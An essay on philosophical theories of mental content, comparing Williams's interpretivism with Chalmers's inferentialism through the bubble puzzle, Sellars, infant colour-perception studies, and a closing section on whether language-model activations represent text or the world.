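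Beliefs and desires form the second layer, because they can be false or unfulfilled even when nothing has malfunctioned, as with Sally's belief about her garden wall. Their contents are whatever makes the person most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. Here Williams adds facts about which beliefs evidence justifies and which actions beliefs and desires justify. He doesn't define these normative facts in physical terms.

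*Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (Pautz 2021) illustrates the theory with a prehistoric Sally who has no public language. She sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Two inner sentences, s1 and s2, come between her perception and action and play the roles of a belief and a desire.

| State | Sensible interpretation | Mud interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | There is a red, round thing there | The same |
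| Belief (s1) | There is a tomato there | There is a chunk of mud there |
| Desire (s2) | To eat a tomato | To eat a chunk of mud |
| Intention | To move her hand in that direction | The same |

The mud interpretation makes Sally's action coherent. If she wants to eat mud and thinks there is some in front of her, she should reach for it. But her perception gives her a reason to believe that something red and round is there, and no reason to believe that there is mud. The sensible interpretation is correct because it makes her respond to her evidence.

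This explanation relies on further assumptions. Sally's perception represents colour and shape, not tomatoes, so her reason to believe that there is a tomato must also come from what she has learned about red, round things on vines. Her desire needs explaining too. Pautz observes in his review of Williams's book that Williams says little about what makes some basic desires more reasonable than others. He suggests that conscious experiences such as pains and pleasant tastes give people reasons to want things, which would explain why a desire for tomatoes makes more sense than a desire for mud.

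Pautz also thinks that Sally has a reason to believe that something round is there because that is how things consciously appear to her, whatever the function of her perceptual state. If so, an exact duplicate of her with no history, like the brain he imagines in empty space, would have the same reason. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) denies this. He admits that it is hard not to think of the duplicate's experience as representing something red. But he argues that it is just as hard not to think that the experience is *supposed* to occur in response to something red, which it isn't, because nothing in the duplicate has a function. He thinks both temptations are the same error. The comparison should persuade people who already think that the duplicate's eyes have no function, but not those who think that appearances represent things whatever their history.

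### The bubble puzzle

Sally perceives and affects only what is fairly near her, in a region we can call her bubble. Suppose the bubble includes everywhere she will ever go. Lewis noticed in the 1980s that her behaviour may not determine what she believes about anything outside it.

Suppose Sally is deciding whether to climb a tree for fruit. On the ordinary interpretation, she is confident that the forest continues beyond the bubble, but on a deviant one, she is confident that nothing is there.

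| What the world might be like | Ordinary degree of belief | Deviant degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the tree, forest beyond the bubble | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Fruit in the tree, nothing beyond | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| No fruit, forest beyond the bubble | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| No fruit, nothing beyond | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Each column adds up to 1 and gives a probability of 0.8 that there is fruit in the tree. If finding fruit has a value of 10 for her and a wasted climb has a value of −5, the expected value of climbing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 on either interpretation, so both predict that she will climb. If she then finds fruit, she can update consistently on either interpretation, and she remains 90 per cent confident that there is a forest outside the bubble on one and that there is nothing outside it on the other. The contents of her perceptions and intentions don't help us choose between the interpretations,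 because they all concern the inside of the bubble.

Williams therefore distinguishes two kinds of rationality. *Structural* rationality is coherence, such as having consistent beliefs and taking the means to one's ends. *Substantive* rationality is responding well to reasons, for example by drawing sensible conclusions from evidence. Wherever Sally has walked, she has found more forest, so she has good inductive grounds for believing that the forest continues. The deviant interpretation makes her coherent but unreasonable. The correct interpretation must make her as rational as possible in both ways.

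Williams rules out twisted meanings for single concepts by the same method. Suppose Sally concludes that all ripe tomatoes are red. On a twisted interpretation, her concept RED applies to red things inside the bubble and green things outside it. Both interpretations fit every tomato she has seen, but only redness is the kind of property that can help explain what people observe. Since a reasonable person looks for good explanations, the ordinary interpretation makes Sally more reasonable. Williams thus derives a preference for natural properties from rationality, whereas other philosophers add that preference as a separate constraint.

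This derivation covers only concepts that people use in explanations. Pautz asks how it could apply to PLUS or GAME, since neither seems to be an explanatory concept. For arithmetic, Williams would start from the principle that two collections have the same number if and only if their members pair off one to one. Some philosophers of mathematics have shown how to define the numerals and operations like addition from this principle and logic. Williams has no specific account of GAME, and says that its content is whatever makes the thinker most rational overall.

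Imogen Dickie objects that natural properties sometimes explain nothing. She imagines that Sally sees several red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do so, but an invisible demon with a tennis racket is hitting them as it pleases. The balls' colour doesn't explain their movement, so the ordinary meaning of RED has no advantage over a twisted one, yet Sally is surely thinking about red balls. Williams replies that an explanation can be good without being true. Sally has misleading evidence, but she draws the conclusion that best explains it. He supports this with Alvin Plantinga's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly functioning system that aims at truth and reliably finds it in normal circumstances, which don't include a world where natural properties explain nothing.

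The reply seems right about Sally, but it makes her thoughts depend on a disputed theory of justification. Interpretivists also disagree about whether rationality is the right standard. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, contrasts Williams's view with Timothy Williamson's, on which the correct interpretation attributes the most knowledge to a person. Siantonas favours the interpretation on which she is best *disposed* to acquire knowledge. In his example, a traveller who trusts timetable boards has a better habit than one who relies on overhearing station staff, even if the boards are sometimes wrong and the staff sometimes right.

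### Language comes last

Public language is the third layer. When a community uses "Grass is green" by convention to express the belief that grass is green, the sentence gets its content from the belief. People have uttered only finitely many sentences, and Williams holds that the rest get their meanings from the simplest set of rules that yields the right meanings for the sentences in use. Language can also affect how thoughts are interpreted, since two people who share a word have some reason to interpret each other's concepts alike. But he holds that the content of language always comes from the content of thought.

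Pautz doubts that this is true of sophisticated thoughts. Suppose Sally, who still has no language, has a brain mechanism that detects exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand and makes her scratch her head. She doesn't believe that there are exactly that many grains, because it only looks to her as if there is a lot of sand. Pautz concludes, as he did about the 167 shells, that she would need a public language to have such a belief. He would therefore let interpretation assign only simple beliefs directly.

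Williams answers with the example of a shepherd who has no language. She watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each one, and shuts the gate after the eleventh. If the flock changes, she waits for a different number. It is natural to say she believes there are eleven sheep in the pen. With a much better memory, she could have beliefs about much larger numbers in the same way. Williams agrees that language matters, but thinks it matters by extending people's memory and letting them reason together.

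Both verdicts seem correct. The sand detector isn't connected to the rest of Sally's thinking, whereas the shepherd's count depends on her memories and plans. Pautz has to show that no such connections, however rich, could support a belief about a very large number, but his example doesn't show this.

### Is perceptual content enough?

Chalmers thinks that Williams uses two powerful resources when one would be enough. If the argument about chaining distances of one metre works, perceptual content is enough to exclude deviant interpretations of what Sally thinks about places beyond the bubble. Williams need only suppose that people often endorse what they perceive, not that perception and thought share a language. When someone sees a certain shade of red and judges that the thing before her has that shade, the step from perception to judgement preserves truth, so her concept can inherit its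 content from the perception.

Chalmers also doubts that induction and morality help determine what people think. He finds it easy to imagine someone with no moral sense, and only a little harder to imagine someone who learns nothing from experience. He finds it much harder to imagine someone who rejects even simple deductions or acts against her own goals. He takes this as evidence that coherence matters more to having beliefs than good induction does. But Williams allows for unreasonable people, since the best interpretation only has to make them as reasonable as possible. Also, if we find it easy to imagine a person who never learns, that may be because we have already decided what her beliefs are about.

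Williams's main answer is that his theory of perception isn't as rich as Chalmers needs. It gives contents to whole perceptual states, not to parts of them that might stand for single relations. One could try to extend it by saying that a part w of a perceptual state stands for a relation S if and only if w has the function of being produced by one thing's bearing S to another.

Let S be the relation of being one metre apart. If we rotate Rosa, Sam and Tina as before, the rotated relation S\* holds between Sam and Tina exactly when Rosa and Sam are one metre apart, and so on round the circle. Necessarily, then, some two of them stand in S if and only if some two of them stand in S\*. So a state that has the function of responding to one condition also has the function of responding to the other, unless functions can distinguish between necessarily equivalent conditions. Williams doesn't want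 to build the assumption that they can into the foundations of his theory. Bent relations are a further problem, because the history of Sally's visual system may not exclude them either.

A defender of Chalmers could again reply that the ordinary relation better explains why her ancestors' responses were useful, but this resembles Williams's appeal to explanation. Chalmers would then be using the preference for natural properties in the theory of perception, while Williams uses it in the theory of belief. Chalmers can avoid this by appealing to acquaintance instead.

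### Validity or rationality?

Chalmers considers truth-preservation, the standard in Peacocke's theory, clearer than rationality. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to endorse what one perceives without first having reason to trust one's senses, but we can see that the step preserves truth without settling this. Rationality is also normative, so if Williams wants to explain content in natural terms, he needs a natural account of what makes people rational, and Chalmers isn't sure there is one.

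Validity alone wouldn't solve the bubble puzzle. An inductive inference can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so the belief that the forest continues and the belief that it stops are equally compatible with all of Sally's valid inferences. Anyone who prefers validity therefore needs a richer theory of perceptual content to exclude deviant interpretations, and the rotated and bent relations make that theory hard to provide. Chalmers also has to select the inferences that matter, because many of a person's inferences aren't meant to be valid, whereas Williams can consider everything at once.

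### Interpretation or inference?

Chalmers also suspects that Williams's theory is already a form of inferentialism. Interpretivists traditionally started with whole people and their behaviour, but Williams usually assigns contents to inner symbols according to how they figure in reasoning. His account of AND is the familiar one based on its inference rules. His account of the concept of moral wrongness relies on the transition from judging that an act is wrong to blaming the person who did it, which Chalmers counts as an inference in his broad sense. Why not say directly that such transitions fix the contents, without appealing to overall rationality?

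Williams replies that an inferentialist needs a general account of which inferences belong to a concept's role, one that covers not just a few good examples like AND but every concept that any thinker could have. He has no such account for CAT, GAME or CARBURETTOR, let alone for concepts that octopuses or aliens might have. He doesn't need one, because the most rational interpretation of the whole person assigns a concept its content even when the concept has no tidy role. If it does have one, interpretivism predicts that the role will fix the content, at least approximately. He concedes that if an inferentialist counted every transition as relevant and judged them all by substantive rationality, the two theories would be hard to tell apart.

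Chalmers had also pointed out that the book gives no detailed version of the theory for creatures without a language of thought. Williams accepts this and supplies one. Every thinker, he now says, has a *tailored* space of possible interpretations, which depends on how that thinker's mind works. For a creature that thinks in sentences, each interpretation in the space assigns contents to word-like symbols and gives rules for combining them. For a creature that thinks in maps, it assigns contents to maps. The revised theory has two parts:

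1. A thinker believes that p if and only if the correct interpretation in her tailored space says, or implies, that she does.
2. The correct interpretation is the one in that space that makes her most rational, given her evidence and her dispositions to act.

The robot with the look-up table no longer shares Karl's beliefs automatically, because its tailored space is different from his. But the revision depends heavily on which space belongs to which creature. Williams says it should be the most detailed space relevant to creatures of that kind, which leaves open how to decide what is relevant to a creature that nobody has yet interpreted.

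### Does hidden wiring matter?

Williams made this revision partly because of Pautz, who gives several cases against the book's requirement that every core belief have a separate inner state. Pautz thinks beliefs depend only on "surface" facts about a person, such as her experiences, her behaviour, what she says aloud or to herself, and how these cause one another.

Pautz imagines an early human whose experiences lead to actions through a network that doesn't divide into separate states for separate beliefs. He sees a tomato and reaches for it just as Sally does. If his brain switched every hour between this arrangement and one with separate states, he would never notice, and it is hard to believe that he would keep losing and regaining all his beliefs. Pautz also imagines someone with no brain at all, whose sense organs directly cause his experiences and whose experiences directly cause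 his actions. He too would seem to believe there is a tomato in front of him.

Another case concerns *what* people believe. Suppose that your inner symbols RED and GREEN swap places for ten seconds, without affecting your experiences or anything you are disposed to say or do. If the symbols keep their usual contents, you briefly believe that grass looks red. Pautz finds this absurd, since you would sincerely insist that nothing had changed.

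Williams no longer requires a separate state for each belief, and his tailored spaces allow for the kinds of thinkers Pautz describes. But he still denies that surface facts are enough. He imagines a creature with all of Sally's conscious experiences and behaviour, but with a giant look-up table connecting them. He says this creature is "as dumb as a toaster" despite its rich experience. Pautz could answer that the table doesn't reproduce the causal connections among Sally's thoughts. But if those connections include the hidden steps between her thoughts, they aren't surface facts. If they require only that an experience somehow contributed to an action, the creature has them too.

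This is a good reason to think that some hidden facts matter, but not that all of them do. The exchange of RED and GREEN remains a problem for the revised theory, because the tailored interpretations of a creature that thinks in sentences still assign contents to its symbols. Williams would have to say either that your beliefs about grass change for ten seconds, or that the exchanged symbols get new contents for that time.

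Lewis's view somewhat supports the verdict that the beliefs change. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) says that the investigator should seek the best interpretation of Karl's kind, not of Karl alone. In a certain model of calculator, one hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. A defective calculator of that model in the same state also has that number in register 17, even if the state now has unusual effects. Similarly, Karl might count as believing that he is a fool because he is in the state that normally plays the role of that belief in humans.

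Pautz resists a similar conclusion about Sally. Suppose a state that has always made her run from lions occurs once when she sees a pebble, and makes her pick it up. Pautz denies that she secretly believes for a moment that there is a lion. Most people would probably agree with him about Sally and with Lewis about the calculator. One reason may be that the calculator's makers decided what its states stand for, whereas nobody decided this for Sally.

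### Where the two theories would come apart

Chalmers asks for a particular kind of concept that interpretivism can explain and inferentialism can't. He would explain CAT by its inferential connections with basic concepts, such as the connections that lead someone to count an animal as a cat. To do this, he needs a way to tell which inferences fix content, and he is still looking for one. If he finds one that works for both humans and octopuses, Williams will lose his main reason for preferring interpretation. Continued failure to find one will favour interpretation, but Williams will still need to show that overall rationality selects cats as the referent of CAT. At present, Williams has more to say about AND and moral wrongness than about CAT.

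Ann's readiness to infer UNTIDY from BACHELOR might be a more specific test, since an inferentialist with an imperfect criterion for which inferences fix content may have to say that her concept excludes tidy men. An interpretivist can also consider that she learned "bachelor" from other people and uses it to communicate with them, which supports giving her concept its usual content and treating the inference as a mistake. This verdict seems better, though Chalmers could reach it too if Ann is disposed to defer to her community.

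A thinker who reasons badly could count against Williams's theory. Suppose that everywhere in her bubble, Sally makes the mistake of expecting less forest ahead the more she has already found in that direction. She also has an inner sentence that means there is no forest beyond the bubble, if its symbols have their usual meanings. If perception fixes the contents of her basic concepts, as Chalmers proposes, then this is what she believes. Williams's theory assigns more reasonable beliefs where it can, so it gives some support to an interpretation on which she believes that the forest continues. But it would be strange if she reasoned well only about places she could never visit. Williams can reply that this interpretation needs such unnatural meanings that it would make the rest of her reasoning even worse. Assessing this reply would require a much more exact account of how to weigh different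 kinds of irrationality against each other.

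## Where perception ends and thought begins

Chalmers and Williams both explain the content of perception differently from the content of belief. This makes sense only if perceiving is different enough from thinking to need its own theory. But the two must also be closely connected, or a person's perceptions couldn't help determine what she believes.

### Taking an experience at face value

Suppose someone sees a tomato of a particular shade, which Chalmers labels red₃₁, takes her experience at face value, and judges that the tomato is red₃₁. Chalmers calls this step *endorsement*. He relies only on the condition that endorsement leads from accurate experiences to true judgements. This is weaker than assuming that perception and thought share a mental language in which the symbol RED₃₁ has the same content in both, although that would be the simplest way for endorsement to pass content from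 perception to thought.

This condition doesn't settle what RED₃₁ means, because the step from an experience of red₃₁ to the judgement would still preserve truth if RED₃₁ meant only "coloured". Chalmers adds that it is natural to regard the step as preserving content, but a theory of content ought to explain this. One explanation is that the thinker also responds to other colours. If an experience of green leads her to judge that a thing is NOT RED₃₁, and this step preserves truth too, then RED₃₁ can't apply to green things. So her concept gets its content from a pattern of steps, some of which already involve NOT.

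Endorsement probably isn't an inference by the standard many philosophers use. *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement* (Ludwig and Munroe, 2020) reviews what philosophers usually require of an inference. It leads from some attitudes, such as beliefs, to others. It differs from a mere association of ideas, it can be bad, and it is something the thinker does rather than something that happens to her. Many philosophers add that she must take her premises to support her conclusion. Endorsement probably fails this last condition, since someone who sees a red tomato usually just comes to believe that it is red, without thinking of her experience as evidence. Chalmers uses "inference" more broadly, and his theory doesn't need endorsement to be an inference in the strict sense.

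### Sellars on the Given

Sellars denied that experience could give people knowledge without any help from concepts they had learned. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), he criticized philosophers who held that all knowledge rests on the sensing of simple items, such as a red patch in the visual field. He argued that they were committed to three claims:

1. Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
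2. Nobody has to learn how to sense red patches.
3. People do have to learn how to know that something is red, because this requires them to classify it.

The claims are inconsistent. If the first two are true, a newborn baby who senses a red patch knows that it is red, which the third rules out. Sellars gives up the first claim. He distinguishes sensing red from knowing that something is red, and he calls the belief that sensing could amount to knowing without any learning the "Myth of the Given".

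Even claims about how things look require prior knowledge. Sellars imagines a tie seller called John who has just installed electric lights. Under them he calls a tie green, then takes it outside and sees that it is blue. He learns to say that such ties *look* green indoors, which avoids claiming that they are green. To say this, he must already know what it is for something to be green and which conditions are good for telling whether it is.

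The argument is about knowledge, but Chalmers needs experience to supply only content. An experience could represent red₃₁ without giving anyone knowledge, just as a photograph can be accurate without anyone understanding it. The argument is a bigger problem for Williams, because his interpretations depend on what a person's perceptions give her reason to believe. If an experience can be a reason only when it involves concepts, as John McDowell holds, perceptual content isn't independent of the content of thought. A common reply, which *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* mentions, is that an experience can support a belief if its content implies what the person believes, even if she lacks the concepts to describe the experience. This seems enough for Williams, though a follower of Sellars would ask what makes the experience a reason *for her*.

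### A parrot that says "red"

Brandom develops Sellars's view into an account of perceptual reports. One could train a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it might be as reliable as a person. On Brandom's view, the parrot still makes no claim, because it doesn't take on the commitments that a person would by saying the same words. He describes the person's response as "making a potential move in a game of giving and asking for reasons" (quoted in Breed 2020, *Perception and Inference*).

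So a person doesn't infer that the tomato is red from anything else, but her belief has content only because of its role in inference. If this is right, perception reliably causes beliefs but has no content for them to inherit. The distance problem then returns, since her report responds as reliably to her retinal image as to the tomato. Brandom can reply that she infers "ripe" from "red", and that retinal images don't ripen. But this helps only if something already fixes what RIPE applies to.

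Tyler Burge objects that infants and many animals perceive things without being able to give reasons. As Breed explains, Burge thinks it is enough that their visual systems work out the probable causes of the stimulation they receive. Breed grants this about infants and animals, but replies that a rational creature's perceptions must also be able to serve as reasons for her beliefs, and concludes that they have conceptual content. But if infants see red things as red before they can reason about colour, an adult's ability to see them that way might not depend on reasoning either.

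### What infants do with colour

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) argues that perception is essentially non-conceptual. He uses "concept" to mean a representation that functions in thought and reasoning. He also holds that perception differs from most thought in format, the structure of its vehicles. Perception is *iconic*, roughly like a picture, and doesn't have the structure of a sentence. But he thinks a perception and a thought can have the same or similar contents. If so, the difference in format doesn't prevent thought from endorsing what perception represents, although it counts against the view that perception and thought share a mental language.

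His main evidence concerns infants between 6 and 11 months old. He argues that they perceive colours as belonging to categories but don't normally use concepts of those categories.

Some of the evidence for categories comes from a 2017 study of infants aged 4 to 6 months by Alice Skelton and colleagues. The study used 14 hues and tested separate groups of infants on 13 pairs, according to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, which reanalyses the data. Infants saw one hue on eight trials and then saw a new one. They tended to look longer at the new hue if the two hues were on opposite sides of certain boundaries, but not if they were on the same side. Block describes the five resulting categories as roughly reddish, yellowish (including orange-brown and yellow-green), greenish, bluish and purplish. Four of the five boundaries match common boundaries in the world's languages.

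Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, tested which features infants use to keep track of objects. In her first experiment, 28 infants aged about four and a half months watched a green ball go behind a screen. Half then saw a green box come out the other side, and the rest saw a green ball. Some saw a wide screen that could hide both objects at once, and others saw a narrow one that couldn't. An infant who concludes from the change of shape that there are two objects should find the narrow screen surprising, and infants who saw the change did look longer when the screen was narrow. Other experiments varied one feature at a time. Infants used size at four and a half months and pattern at seven and a half, but they didn't use colour until eleven and a half.

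Block also cites an experiment by Tremoulet, Leslie and Hall (2000), in which 12-month-olds saw two objects come out from behind a screen and go back, one after the other. When the screen rose, the infants looked longer if an object had changed shape but not if it had changed colour. They had to remember the first object for about four seconds while the second came and went. Block takes this to require working memory, which makes information available for reasoning.

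Brandom could accept that these infants have no concept of red, since he would say the same of the parrot. The experiments count against him only if the infants *represent* colours and don't merely respond to them differently. Block notes that they get bored with one colour, become interested in a new one, and prefer a normally coloured face to a blue one. This suggests that they are aware of colours, but a follower of Brandom needn't agree that this awareness has content. The results more directly threaten the view that perceiving a category always involves using a concept of it.

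### Two doubts about the experiments

*Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* disputes both parts of Block's argument. An infant who looks longer at a new hue is comparing it with one she remembers, so the categories may arise in memory. Better evidence comes from experiments in which infants look at a coloured patch faster when the background belongs to a different category. But vision could produce this effect without representing any category, if it shifts the shades people see towards a few central ones. Suppose that pure blue is at 0 on a scale and pure green at 10, and that vision moves every shade a fifth of the way towards the nearer of the two. Shades at 4 and 6 would then look further apart than shades at 2 and 4, although both pairs are equally far apart on the scale.

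| Actual shade | Perceived shade | Perceived difference from the shade above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

The actual shades are equally far apart, but the two on either side of the boundary look much more different from each other than other neighboring shades do. An infant would therefore find a green patch on a blue background quickly, even if no state of her visual system represented blue in general.

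A study of monkeys makes it less likely that vision alone produces shared colour categories. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, found that macaques, whose visual systems encode colour as ours do, share no colour categories, though one monkey had a category of its own. They infer that shared categories require something like language. That can't be the whole explanation if infants have such categories before they can speak. Maule and Franklin (2019), in *Color categorization in infants*, suggest that infants' categories come from early mechanisms that compare signals from the cones in the eye, but macaques presumably have these mechanisms too.

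The other doubt is whether infants really fail to use concepts of colour. In *Priming infants to attend to color and pattern information*, Wilcox and Chapa (2004) began by showing infants a red container used to pour salt and a green one used to pound a peg. Infants of seven and a half months then looked longer when a red ball went behind the narrow screen and a green one came out. Block thinks that this training may have given them a rudimentary concept of colour. According to the critical article, it is simpler to suppose that they already had the concept and learned that it was relevant.

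Kaldy and Blaser (2009) got a similar result without such training. They chose changes of colour and shape that were equally noticeable to 9-month-olds, then hid an object behind a screen for two seconds. Infants looked longer at both kinds of change, and their interest in the colour changes lasted more trials. This is a serious problem for Block's claim, because Wilcox's infants may have seen and classified the colours but not found the change important. But it doesn't show that infants have colour concepts. The critical article concedes that infants' expectations about hidden objects might themselves be non-conceptual, in which case none of these experiments would settle the question.

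Block also cites the case of an adult, a former car-paint expert. A stroke severely impaired his ability to name colours other than black, white and grey, but left his perception of colour largely intact. He could still say that flamingos are pink, and he worked out that a sample was red by noticing that it was the colour of blood. This case suggests that seeing colours doesn't depend on being able to apply colour concepts to what one sees.

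Chalmers's theory is compatible with either side of this dispute. If perception represents red as a category, RED can inherit its content directly. If perception represents only particular shades, it can supply concepts like RED₃₁, and the thinker's readiness to apply RED to some shades and not others can fix RED's boundary. RED would then depend partly on inference, and concepts of particular shades would be more basic than he suggests.

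### Unconscious inference

The separation between the two theories would also break down if perception consisted of inferences. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that people see by unconsciously inferring the causes of their sensations. According to many recent theories, the brain does this by Bayesian reasoning, which combines sensory evidence with prior expectations.

Ludwig and Munroe use size perception as an example. An object's perceived size is proportional to its perceived distance multiplied by the angle it takes up in the visual field. If the angle is 0.1 radians, an object should look about 0.2 metres across at a distance of two metres, and about a metre across at ten metres. The visual system seems to infer size from angle and distance. This would also explain the Ponzo illusion, in which the upper of two equal bars looks longer because converging lines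 make it seem further away.

Ludwig and Munroe deny that this is real inference. Perceivers have no access to these steps, so if inference requires taking premises to support a conclusion, some smaller agent inside them would have to do it. Explaining that agent's reasoning by appeal to further agents would never end, and if it can be explained without them, the same kind of explanation could have been given for the perceiver. Burge gives another reason for doubt in *Reply to Block* (2014), where he says that the earliest states in perception carry information but have no conditions of accuracy, so they couldn't serve as premises.

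We can still call these steps inferences if we don't think that inference requires a subject who takes premises to support conclusions. But the steps don't fix what perceptual states represent. Suppose that each state for distance represented twice the distance we think it does, and each state for size twice the size. The rule relating size to angle and distance would still hold. So even if perception is inferential, a theory of perceptual content still needs something like information or function to connect these states with actual distances, such as what usually causes them or how they guide reaching.

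### Maps and approximate numbers

Some mental states are hard to place on either side of Block's border. He says he struggled most with how to fit in *core cognition*, a group of basic abilities for dealing with things like objects, agents and number. *Between Perception and Thought* objects that some cognition has the same format as perception, so Block's account at best separates sentence-like thought from everything else. The article proposes instead that perception depends on current stimulation in a way that other cognition doesn't.

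The map in a rat's hippocampus has a format more like a picture than a sentence, but the rat can use it to plan a route to a place it can't see. If the entrance to a burrow collapses overnight, the map will be wrong about the entrance, although nothing in the rat has malfunctioned. By the test Williams applied to Sally's belief about her garden wall, the map belongs with beliefs. His revised theory allows interpretations to assign contents to maps, but he would have to say what makes a rat reasonable, including what its experience gives it reason to expect in places it hasn't explored.

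Chalmers can't easily treat the rat's map as he treats the concept of knowledge, because a rat presumably has no descriptions from which to infer whether its map is correct. He could use Shea's theory, on which the map represents places because the rat exploits the map's correspondence to them. The first tier would then include more than perception, and acquaintance couldn't explain everything in that tier, since a rat planning its route needn't be conscious of every place on the map.

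Humans and many animals also have an approximate sense of number. It follows Weber's law, so how easily they can tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them. Telling 8 dots from 16 is about as easy as telling 40 from 80, while telling 40 from 41 is nearly impossible without counting. Block thinks that people can perceive approximate number. But people can also compare dots they see with dots they remember, and it would be odd if "about forty" got its content from one source while the dots were in view and from another once they were gone.

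Chalmers can put these states in the first tier too, but he can't get the concept SUCCESSOR from them, because a state that doesn't distinguish 40 from 41 can't single out the next number. Williams has to explain why such a state means "about forty" and not "exactly forty". He can say that the approximate belief is more reasonable, since a glance at the dots doesn't justify the exact one. That explanation works for a pigeon only if pigeons can also have beliefs that go beyond their evidence.

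## What a language model's internal states carry information about

A pigeon estimating the number of grains on the ground can see them, whereas grains have affected a text-only language model only through what people wrote about them. Informational semantics and teleosemantics are the natural theories to apply to such a model, because researchers can often record its internal states and know how training produced them.

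### Activations and probes

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each vector using the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can depend on whether the text has mentioned a river or a loan. The model uses the last vector to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*, which change with each input, unlike its *weights*, which stay fixed once training ends. Researchers can test whether activations carry information about a feature, such as whether a noun is plural, by recording the activations for many inputs and labeling each input. They then train a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict the labels from the activations alone. If the probe also predicts the labels of new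 inputs, the activations carry information about the feature.

### The text, the writer and the cow

Suppose a model processes 1,000 reports about a field, and 100 of them say that there is a cow in it. An activation state R occurs for exactly those 100. The writers are mostly honest and observant. On 100 occasions the writer believes there is a cow, and 95 of those writers report one. On 100 occasions there really is a cow, and 90 of the reports say so. Since R occurs in 0.1 of all cases, Usher's measure gives these scores:

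| Candidate for what R represents | How often R then occurs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The text says there is a cow | 1.00 | 3.32 bits |
| The writer believes there is a cow | 0.95 | 3.25 bits |
| There is a cow | 0.90 | 3.17 bits |

R makes all three more probable, but the text scores highest. By Dretske's stricter definition, R carries only the information that the text says there is a cow, because only this has a probability of 1 given R. Treating the writer's honesty and good eyesight as channel conditions would be as hard to justify as choosing daylight was for COW. The distance problem therefore arises here too, with the writer's mind as an extra link in the chain.

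The disjunction problem also arises here. R occurs when a writer lies about a cow or mistakes a horse for one, and in a more realistic example it would also occur with fairy tales and grammar exercises. So R indicates "a cow, or a lie about one, or a cow in a story". Fodor could point out that R has many triggers, including "vache" and "the animal Tom was milking". That counts against R meaning any particular word, but all of these triggers are still text.

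Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science. He argues that language models directly represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct, and not the world. But he is asking what a whole model represents in the way a scientific model does, and the answer needn't settle what R means.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that indirect connections can be enough to carry information. Cats cause text about cats, which causes activations. A barometer reading indicates a storm although neither causes the other, because falling pressure produces both. This shows that R can carry information about cows, but not that R represents cows rather than text. R may carry information about text at least as well, just as the barometer indicates the pressure at least as well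 as the storm.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a better comparison in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet can have thoughts about it because they learned of it from others. A language model's internal states could be about uranium in the same way. However, a person who hears about uranium can already think about metals and weight, and probably got some of those thoughts through perception. In a later Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's complete dependence on other people's words is a substantial difference.

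Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the opposite case in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that the castaways never notice the switch. They then ask whether the octopus's messages would mean anything in themselves.

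Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus represents. They suggest that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what sort of world produced the text it receives, as scientists do about things too small to see. But a hypothesis already has content, so forming hypotheses can't explain how the system's states first got their content.

### Harding's three conditions

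Activations may carry information that a model never uses. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, makes the general point that a medium can vary in more ways than the operations on it are sensitive to. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore asks for more than a successful probe. She divides a network at some layer, so that the part before it turns an input into an activation vector and the part after it turns this vector into an output. On her proposal, the pattern of activations across the inputs of a task represents a property Z if three conditions hold:

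- **Information:** the pattern bears information about Z.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the vector for an input could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

A vector misrepresents Z if it leads the later part of the network to treat an input as having a label the input doesn't have. In one of Harding's examples, the model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Probing could show whether the activations carry information about parts of speech. If the model uses this information, removing it without otherwise changing the vector should make the model's judgements worse. If the researcher's explanation is right, changing the part that marks "waltzes" as a verb should make the model accept the sentence.

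Being a noun is a property of words in a text, so whether the model represents text or the world matters little in that case, but it does matter for cows. If a report of a cow in a field is a lie, R misrepresents the field only if the later layers use R to deal with what is in the field. If they use R to predict the rest of the report, R may have worked exactly as it should. The third condition therefore depends on the task.

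*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The amount of information that X carries about Y is H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink because nothing he does with the map is related to ink.

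Unlike Shea, Yetman doesn't tie representation to success. Someone who always aligns a map with his compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but he is still using a map. Yetman argues that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models, and he stays neutral about whether those representations are about text or the wider world.

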